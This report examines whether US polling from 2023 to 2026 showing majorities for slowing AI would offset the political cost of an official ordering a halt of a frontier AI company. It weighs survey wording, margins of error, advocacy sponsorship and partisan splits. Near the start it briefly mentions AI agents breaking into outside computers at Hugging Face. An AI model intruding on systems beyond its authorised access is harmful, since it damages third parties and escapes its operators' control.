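# Public support for slowing AI and the political cost of ordering a halt

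## The argument that public opinion offsets the cost of a halt

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop, and most respondents have wanted it to go slower. Lawmakers have meanwhile begun to write bills that would let a government order a leading AI company to stop. Such an order would eliminate jobs and reduce market value, and the official who signed it could expect criticism for both at the next election. Some advocates of slower development cite the polls to make what this report calls the counterweight argument, that public support for slowing AI offsets what an official would lose politically by ordering a halt.

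California is the closest current example of a government considering the power to order a halt. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, one of which would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. The power would apply when a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to contain its own system, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but by late November 2026 he wanted action on the new bills within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). At the federal level, President Donald Trump's administration runs a voluntary review of new models that gives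 it no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Suppose the California bills pass and a company's AI agents start breaking into outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI firm Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The company wants to keep the model running for another week while it fixes the problem. The governor has to decide whether to sign an order halting the model.

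Signing the order would put people out of work, and local reporters could interview them. Share prices would fall, and so would the retirement savings of people who have never used the product. The governor would also face the argument about competition with China. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*), and any opponent of the governor could repeat the line. Civil libertarians would object too. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.

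The governor's staff could cite a poll to argue that public support offsets the political cost of a halt. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 64 percent of US adults held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competition with China. The governor could use these results to answer the charge that a halt helps Beijing, though most adults in the same survey also rated growing the economy as highly important.

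### Halt, pause, slowdown and ban

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four different policies as one.

A halt is a government order that makes a named AI company stop training or offering its most advanced models. The California power would produce a halt if an official used it against a company's leading system, but it could also be used in more limited ways. Newsom's panel has several layers of intervention in mind, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The level of intervention matters for public opinion because a voter who likes the idea of cutting off one rogue agent may object to shutting down a product that millions of people use.

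A slowdown is any policy or agreement that lowers the pace of AI development without stopping it. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI could keep training and selling throughout, so an official can infer very little about support for a halt from support for that request. The public also seems to distinguish the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey from September 2026, summed up its finding as a wish to slow development "but not stop it".

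A pause is a stop that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. In the best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. About 60 percent of the public supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). But that pause would have applied to every laboratory at once and left GPT-4 on sale. A halt applies to one company while its rivals carry on, may have no end date, and can remove a model that businesses already depend on. Someone could therefore consistently support the pause and oppose a halt.

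A ban is a legal prohibition on a class of systems or facilities, with or without an end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically useful work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly accepts it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. Nobody sells superintelligence, so a respondent who agrees gives up a possible future product and keeps every product now on the market, which a halt would not guarantee.

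Writers on the subject do not keep to these definitions. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centers, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht discussed it as a version of a pause. Under the definitions above, it is a ban on a class of facilities, and the difference matters when reading polls. Superville and Tang note that people object to data centers because of farmland, water and electricity bills. A voter with those objections may not mind if OpenAI trains the same model in another state.

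### The five premises

The counterweight argument has been around, in a compressed form, since the first wave of polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, launched in August 2023 with a survey in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. Its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, went straight from that majority to the conclusion that politicians are "incentivized to support AI slowdown policies". There are several steps inside that "incentivized", and a halt needs one more than a slowdown does. Written out, the argument runs:

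1. A majority of the public wants AI to develop more slowly.
2. That wish extends to a halt.
3. The support would survive the losses that a halt causes.
4. It is strong enough to move votes.
5. Officials notice it and respond.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps depend on each other. Suppose 64 of 100 voters want AI slowed, and half of those would also accept a halt. That leaves 32. If a quarter of the 32 change their minds once layoffs begin, 24 remain. If one in ten of the 24 cares enough to let the issue decide their vote, the official gains two or three votes, though some of those voters would have supported the official anyway. If five of the 100 lose a job or a large part of their savings, and half of them vote against the official because of it, the official loses two or three votes, which roughly cancels the gain from the original majority of 64.

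Real proportions may be much more favorable to the official, but a weak result at any one step reduces every later figure, however large the initial majority. If premise 2 fails, voters would be grateful for a different policy from the one the official chose. If premise 3 fails, support exists on the day of the order but is gone by the election. If premise 4 fails, the public approves of the halt but votes on other issues, such as grocery prices. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute conceded in the same 2023 announcement that AI was "less salient" than other political topics, meaning that it mattered less to voters. AI has since become a prominent election issue.

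If premises 1 to 4 are true, an official who ordered a halt would have some political protection. Premise 5 is needed because an official who doubts that protection, or never hears of it, will decide as if it didn't exist. The argument could therefore be right about voters but still fail to predict what governments do.

The premises also tend to become stronger or weaker together. A serious accident would probably increase public support for a halt, tolerance of its costs and concern about the issue at the same time. Evidence from calm periods may therefore understate the support an official would have in the kind of emergency the California power is designed for. It could also overstate that support if the company contains the accident and the public sees only the layoffs.

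### "Good policy, bad politics"

Advocates who read the polls as a mandate make two claims. The first is that politicians ought to do what a large majority wants. The second is that doing so is in their own interest, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute warned that policymakers who fail to legislate risk looking "out of touch with Americans". Only the second claim bears on whether public opinion offsets the political cost of a halt, because an official can have a democratic mandate for an act that ends their career.

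Other people who share the advocates' fear of advanced AI and would welcome a pause still think that calling for one is a political mistake. They would rather demand independent audits, incident reports and proof of safety before release, all of which are awkward to oppose in public. If no developer could prove its most advanced models safe, those models would not be released, without legislators having to vote for a pause.

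Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, goes further and calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". He asks readers to grant the risks and judge the politics alone. Support for a pause, he observes, comes from the populist left and the populist right, including Senator Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Earlier ideas that both wings backed, such as a cap on credit card interest, failed because a bill needs moderates to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Attacking a pause, he argues, is also an easy way for moderates to show that their own, milder AI proposals are not hostile to growth. By his account, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data center bill within hours, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". If a pause did pass, Leicht expects it to be the version that an angry coalition could agree on before an election. It would apply only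 domestically, with the international treaty put off, and development would move abroad.

A pause advocate's point-by-point reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, objects that all this assumes the political climate will stay roughly as it is. It cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. It also predicts that the national security establishment would resist a pause by the United States alone, and that the president would veto one or negotiate an international version. Leicht answered that this leaves a very narrow path, because the movement would have to be strong enough to get a pause through Congress yet too weak to stop security officials from delaying it for months or years while diplomats talked. Leicht's argument is stronger on that point, but the reply's objection about the political climate is fair, since a count of friendly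 senators in one season doesn't settle how the climate will change.

Both sides are mostly arguing about legislation, though, and a single governor or cabinet secretary could order a halt under an existing power without 60 Senate votes. Leicht's account of how moderates behave still applies, because an official who had just stopped a major company would need defenders quickly, and the senators best placed to reassure nervous voters might be the first to withdraw their support.

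The policy half of the dispute is largely about China. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* warns that a unilateral halt could erode the advantages democracies now hold. Roussel and colleagues tested this reasoning with a game-theoretic model in which two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The value of winning safely is set at 1, and the loss from catastrophe can be larger than that. When the loss is high enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. When it is low and the states are nearly level, both race, even if they know it may end in catastrophe. In between, it is rational for the leader to pause while the state behind keeps racing. A halt imposed on an American company without any agreement with Beijing would most resemble this last case. In the model, then, a country can be better off losing ground,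 but Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, and the states in their model don't face elections.

### How a poll works

Premise 1 rests entirely on surveys, and the other premises rest partly on them. Pollsters question a sample, a small group that stands in for the whole population. For instance, CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,064 US adults on May 13–15, 2026.

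No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If women are 51 percent of adults but 60 percent of the sample, each woman's answer counts as 0.85 of a response and each man's as about 1.23. CBS News weighted its sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting can only correct for traits the pollster measures. If people who worry about technology are more likely to take surveys on it, weighting by age and education will not remove that bias.

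The margin of error describes how far a poll result may be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample and a result near 50 percent, it is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, in percentage points, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 2,064 people that gives 2.2 points. CBS News reported 2.7, which is a normal difference because weighting some respondents more heavily than others reduces the effective sample size, in this case to about 1,300. The margin is much larger for small groups. A national sample of this size would include about 240 Californians, with a margin above six points, so a governor could not rely heavily on their results.

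The margin-of-error formula also assumes that respondents were chosen at random. Many AI polls instead use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer online surveys, often for small rewards. The margin printed with these polls is therefore reliable only if weighting has corrected for the ways panel members differ from the public. Some firms recruit by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which costs more but avoids part of the problem.

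A poll's sponsor usually decides what to ask and which results to put in the headline. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The institute had been campaigning for a pause since 2023, and the phrase "until safety is proven" mentions a benefit but no drawback. This doesn't make the figure false, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll backed up the institute's result on superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute. But a sponsor's summary is worth checking against the full results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's 2023 announcement gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent in its opening lines and 86 percent a few paragraphs later.

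## What polls from 2023 to 2026 found

The first premise, that a majority of the public wants AI to develop more slowly, is well supported for the United States. In every national poll described below that asked about pace, about half or more of respondents preferred slower development. In the polls that did not force a choice between two sides, no more than 8 percent wanted faster development. The results vary much more on who makes up the majority and whether it is growing.

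### 2023 and 2024

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute on July 18–21, 2023, four months after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. In that poll, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. Separately, 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, a figure that is easy to mistake for the slowdown result. Voters supported having a federal agency regulate AI by more than three to one, and Republicans supported it by two to one.

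*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which questioned nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. One wave, with 1,099 respondents between May and July, also found widespread support for slowing down and regulating several kinds of AI development. Some of this support may have been shallow. In the same project, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI (AI that can have good and bad experiences), though few of them can have thought much about the subject before the survey.

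In 2024 pollsters asked more often about regulation than about speed. A YouGov poll that September found that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Of the 40 industries YouGov asked about, AI was the one Americans most wanted to regulate. In January 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 77 percent of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI. These results support the first premise only indirectly, because a voter can want labels on AI-generated political ads without objecting to the pace of development.

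### 2025

The Harris poll behind Axios' *Americans to business* asked whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, or develop it quickly and accept mistakes along the way. Respondents chose slow development by 77 percent to 23. The two figures add up to 100, so people with no firm view had to pick a side, and the phrase "get it right" makes the slow option attractive.

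Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, surveyed 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4. It told them that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent were in favor, 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. A little over half of the supporters, 36 percent of the whole sample, were strongly in favor. An official who expects trouble over a decision would probably care more about the 36 percent than the 67 percent.

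The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5. According to Public Citizen's list, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several at once. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work in AI and machine learning, yet 52 percent of them also supported unrestricted development. The 73 percent is therefore the share who find slow development acceptable, and the share who would choose it over every other approach is probably lower.

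Fox News asked registered voters in December whether they preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage risks to the country, or rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together. It is some of the better evidence from that year because the question included a serious reason to prefer rapid progress.

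### 2026

In 2026, several large polling organizations asked whether AI was advancing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The Pew Research Center had the largest sample, 5,119 adults in February. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, three-quarters said too quickly.

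In March, two-thirds of Americans also told Ipsos, another polling company, that AI is moving too fast. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in September 2025, 80 percent of Americans said the world as a whole was changing too fast. Some of the people who think AI moves too fast presumably think so about most things, and three-quarters of Americans also told Ipsos that people need to keep up with AI's advance. The majority is real, but these results suggest that part of it expresses a general discomfort with change that no government order would relieve.

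In a May YouGov poll for The Economist, 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, the highest figure of the year on this question, while 27 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent too slow. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 27 percent called the pace about right, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the share who found it too slow as 8 percent.

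A poll earlier that month found a lower share. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast. A new organization founded by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its top targets.

The table gives the main results on pace, in date order.

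| Poll | Dates | Sample | Choice offered | Slower side | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (YouGov) | July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up development | 72% | 8% |
| Axios (Harris) | 2025 | Americans | Slow and right, or quick with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Verasight | July 30–Aug. 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% | 16% opposed |
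| Bryson Gillette (Future of Life Institute) | Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose a pause until safety is proven | 64% | – |
| Balara (Fox News) | Dec. 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | Too quickly, too slowly, about right, not sure | 63% | 2% |
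| Ipsos | March 2026 | Americans | Whether the pace is too fast | 66% | – |
| YouGov (The Economist) | May 2026 | Americans | Too fast, too slow, about right | 71% | 2% |
| Gold (Bores's organization) | Sept. 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | About half | – |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, too slow, about right | 64% | 8% |

These majorities do not depend on how firms recruit respondents. NORC selects its panel at random and found 64 percent, not far below the 71 percent among YouGov's paid volunteers.

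The majorities on regulation are at least as large. In March 2026, 74 percent of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University telephoned said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 13 percent said it was, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 51 percent said AI was moving faster than they had expected. That doesn't show they wanted it to slow down, since someone can be surprised by AI's progress and pleased about it. In September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to a later release under the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

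### Is the majority growing?

The 72 percent of July 2023 and the 64 percent of September 2026 do not show that support for slowing AI has fallen, because the July 2023 poll asked voters what they preferred to happen and the September 2026 poll asked adults how they judged the current pace. The pace results in the table cannot show a trend over the three years, since none has an earlier result from the same pollster using the same wording. Within 2026, the four polls by Pew, Ipsos, YouGov and AP-NORC range from 63 to 71 percent and show no clear trend.

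Some pollsters did repeat questions about regulation. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share saying the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. If the earlier sample was about as large as the later one, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly four points, so the five-point increase is probably real but small.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in both February–March and June–July 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" went from 65 to 68 percent (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of seven, so opinion may not have moved. Almost everyone in the second round had also taken part in the first, which makes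 the result more informative than a comparison of two separate samples. The survey was evidently able to detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose by about 12 points over the same four months.

General attitudes toward AI have moved more, and not always in the same direction. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac, which asked about harm in people's daily lives, found a rise from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Fox News found that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points in two years, to 63 percent in December 2025.

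Americans have become more uneasy since 2025, while demand for regulation has risen slightly from an already high level. The trend has not been steady, though. In Gallup's polling, attitudes softened for two years while AI companies kept releasing new models. They could soften again, so an official who signs an order today cannot assume that opinion will be at least as favorable on election day.

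Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. This is a problem for anyone who wants the government to use new powers, because many people who want more regulation must also doubt that the government would regulate well. They might approve of a halt in principle and still doubt the competence of the official who ordered it.

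### Polls with a cause behind them

Most of the organizations in the table have no declared position on how fast AI should develop, but the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute do. In its 2023 announcement, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said that it would "pressure lawmakers to take action" and that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Readers seldom learn about poll results that hurt such a sponsor's case. A list such as Public Citizen's adds a second round of selection, because its purpose is to show lawmakers that public opinion is against them.

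An advocacy group may also explain the subject before asking about it. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey read descriptions of AI that matches or greatly exceeds human experts before they answered questions on its benefits and risks. The text presented supporters and critics fairly evenly. Respondents also read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks. They had probably thought about advanced AI for longer than most voters have when they answered the questions on a pause.

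Polls by advocacy groups should be read separately from other polls, but the two kinds found surprisingly similar support for a pause. Verasight, which has no campaign to promote, found 67 percent for a pause until stronger regulations are in place. Two months later the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found 64 percent for a pause until safety is proven. The wording differed, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign that advocates' polls find much higher support.

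On the pace of AI development, the 72 percent from 2023 is just above the independent results of 2026, and the poll for Bores's organization is well below them. The Bores result gains some credibility because a group seeking the largest possible number would not have wanted a result of half. Its low figure is also hard to explain. The poll sampled registered voters, whereas the AP-NORC poll two weeks later covered all adults, but that alone seems unlikely to account for a difference of about 14 points. Different answer options may be responsible.

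Polls from advocates have probably had more influence on what pollsters ask than on the size of the majority. They helped make the pause and the ban on superintelligence standard survey topics, but nobody has done the same for an order that stops one company.

### Party, sex and age

Majorities of both parties want slower development or more regulation, but the Democratic majorities are usually larger.

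| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, Sept. 2025, in Public Citizen's list | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Government does too little to regulate AI | 88% | 59% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
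| Labow, Sept. 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on whether the government does enough, which is partly a question about the Trump administration. Answers to such questions depend strongly on who is in power. In Pew's polls, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 percent in 2024, under Joe Biden, to 74 percent in 2026, under Trump, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent.

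The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll, against nine in YouGov's poll four months earlier, although a question about pace ought to be less prone to this effect. Perhaps Trump's public arguments against slowing down moved some Republicans over the summer, but two polls by different firms are weak evidence for that. The Republican majority is also slightly uncertain. If two-fifths of AP-NORC's respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be between four and five points, so the true figure could be below half. A Democratic governor of California could count on broad agreement in their party that AI is moving too fast, while a Republican official would face a party that is nearly split.

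Women are more wary of AI than men are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Fox News found women more likely than men to favor the careful approach. Bryson Gillette classed 17 percent of adults as comfortable with companies developing expert-level AI under current conditions, and almost two-thirds of them were men. But nearly equal shares of women (75 percent) and men (72 percent) told Quinnipiac that the government does too little to regulate AI.

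The results by age contradict each other. In YouGov's poll, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. In the Axios poll, 91 percent of baby boomers favored going slowly, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials, the least cautious generation. Fox News found the reverse of YouGov's pattern, with voters under 30 more likely than voters over 65 to support a slower pace, possibly because the faster option in that poll mentioned China and older voters took that more seriously.

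In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to want more regulation, at 64 percent, compared with 74 percent of adults under 30. But only 213 respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is nearly nine points. These polls establish little about age beyond majority support in every group for a slower approach to AI.

Young adults' views, however, are changing faster than those of older adults. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. The share rose as they became more familiar with AI, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity will reassure the public. Pew found a similar pattern among adults overall. About half used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024, and most still said AI was advancing too quickly.

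People who use AI regularly seem slightly less likely to want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 percent of heavy users wanted more, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. Most heavy users still agree that the government has done too little, even though they would lose the most convenience from a halt.

### Britain and the European Union

The American majorities may not exist elsewhere. Ipsos surveys 32 countries for its AI Monitor, and in 2026 it found that people in Europe and North America were on average more likely to feel nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were more pessimistic than people in most of the 32 countries about AI's effect on jobs and disinformation. Europeans seem to share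 the American unease, perhaps in a weaker form. But people can be nervous about AI without wanting to slow it, and a regional average could hide large differences between Britain and the members of the European Union. The Union also has its own AI Act, so a German who says the government should do more is asking for an addition to an existing law, while an American may be asking for the first one. A British minister or a European commissioner who wanted to rely on the counterweight argument would need polls that ask their own voters about the pace of AI development.

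## How the answer changes with the question

The second premise of the counterweight argument is that people who want AI to develop more slowly would also support a halt. Pollsters have asked about pauses and bans far more often than about an order against one company, so most of the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a majority will accept a stop when the only alternative is doing nothing, but that much of this majority prefers a milder option when pollsters offer one.

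### Asking about a pause

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It tried three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Support ranged from 58 to 61 percent and opposition from 19 to 23 percent.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, then repeated the poll with a more neutral question. Respondents sometimes give the answer they think a pollster wants, which survey researchers call a demand effect, and mentioning 1,000 technology leaders gives them a strong hint about which answer that is. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) therefore told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. Of the 2,444 adults they polled on April 14, 51 percent supported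 a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

Rethink Priorities found 7 to 10 points less support than YouGov. The neutral answer, which a fifth of its respondents chose, may have mattered more than the opposing view in its question. One of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60 percent still supported the pause.

The share of respondents who take no side can change a headline result a great deal. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of some 28 surveys, lists two more YouGov results on a six-month pause. In one, 56 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it, so about a quarter took no side. In the other, 80 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it, so almost everyone took a side. Among people who did take a side, support was 74 percent in the first and 81 percent in the second,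 a gap of seven points instead of 24.

The same thing happened in 2025 with questions about speed. The Axios poll, which split 77 to 23 percent in favor of going slowly, had no "unsure" option. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a progressive advocacy group, included one. It found that 54 percent preferred more government oversight even if AI progressed more slowly, 23 percent preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23 percent were unsure. Excluding the unsure, 70 percent chose the slower option. The two polls probably describe much the same public, but an official should prefer the results that include the unsure, because an opponent's advertisements would try to win those people over.

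Most of the 2023 questions also left open who would do the pausing. The open letter called on laboratories to stop, and a respondent could picture companies agreeing to a pause among themselves. In Elsey and Moss's poll, support for a pause did not differ by party, but Democrats were more favorable than Republicans to a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. One explanation they offer is that people were thinking of a self-imposed pause. If so, some of the support in these polls is for a pause that no official would have to order.

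In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked YouGov's respondents about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AI Impacts reports that 49 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Of the 2023 questions, this one was the closest to an ordered halt, although the pause would have covered every laboratory. Supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one but were no longer a clear majority. Rethink Priorities found almost the same split, 51 to 25, so the words "legally enforced" may not be the reason support was lower.

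### A middle option

The research company Public First asked in 2023 whether AI development should accelerate, slow down or continue at around the same pace. Only 33 percent wanted it to slow down, while 39 percent wanted it to continue at the same pace and 11 percent wanted it to accelerate.

That is less than half the 72 percent that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found in the same year. The institute asked voters to choose between slowing down and speeding up, so those content with the current pace had no obvious answer. Its announcement said 8 percent wanted to speed up, but AI Impacts lists that figure as 12 percent and attaches the 8 percent to a separate question, in which 82 percent preferred to "go slowly and deliberately". The announcement may have combined the two results. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with Public First.

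The first premise would be doubtful if later polls had matched Public First's, but far fewer people now choose the middle option. In 2026, 19 percent chose it in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 27 percent did in the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported. People may have changed their minds since 2023, but some of the difference may come from the question, since it is easier to complain that AI is moving too fast than to ask for someone to slow it down.

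Other questions from 2023 did not separate slowing AI from stopping it. In one of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's polls, 62 percent agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". People who wanted only a slowdown and people who wanted every laboratory closed would both have agreed. The result is therefore evidence for the first premise, but not for or against the second.

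### Answers from people with no view

Wording has more effect on people who have not thought about a subject. Between 1956 and 1960, researchers asked the same Americans the same questions several times. On some issues, many people switched sides from one interview to the next, apparently at random. In an analysis published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered because an interviewer wanted an answer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

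John Zaller, another political scientist, offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people have a mix of thoughts about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind when they are asked. A question that mentions worried technology leaders makes people think of danger, and one that mentions China makes them think of competition, so the same person can answer the two differently and be sincere both times.

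The two accounts have different consequences for an official considering a halt. If Converse is right about AI, part of the majority has no real opinion. If Zaller is right, the majority is real on the day of the poll, but news about layoffs could bring other thoughts to mind and produce a different majority a month later.

Poll respondents also tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a bias called acquiescence. It is strongest among people without a firm view, because agreeing is the easiest way for them to get through the survey. Questions that ask whether respondents agree with a single proposal are therefore likely to overstate support for it.

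There are good reasons to suspect that some answers in polls about AI are non-attitudes, given by people who have no real opinion. AI Impacts reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1 percent in one survey and 15 percent in another, depending on how the pollster framed the question. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss found that 48 percent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Elsey and Moss had offered a finer scale of answers. Elsey and Moss wrote that more work was needed to ensure that questions about AI measure real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions".

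Zaller also argued that people take many of their thoughts on an issue from politicians they trust, which would help explain why some answers about AI change with the party in power. In late 2024, while Joe Biden was president, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence barely changed. The parties differed less on strict regulation in August 2026, when 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted it.

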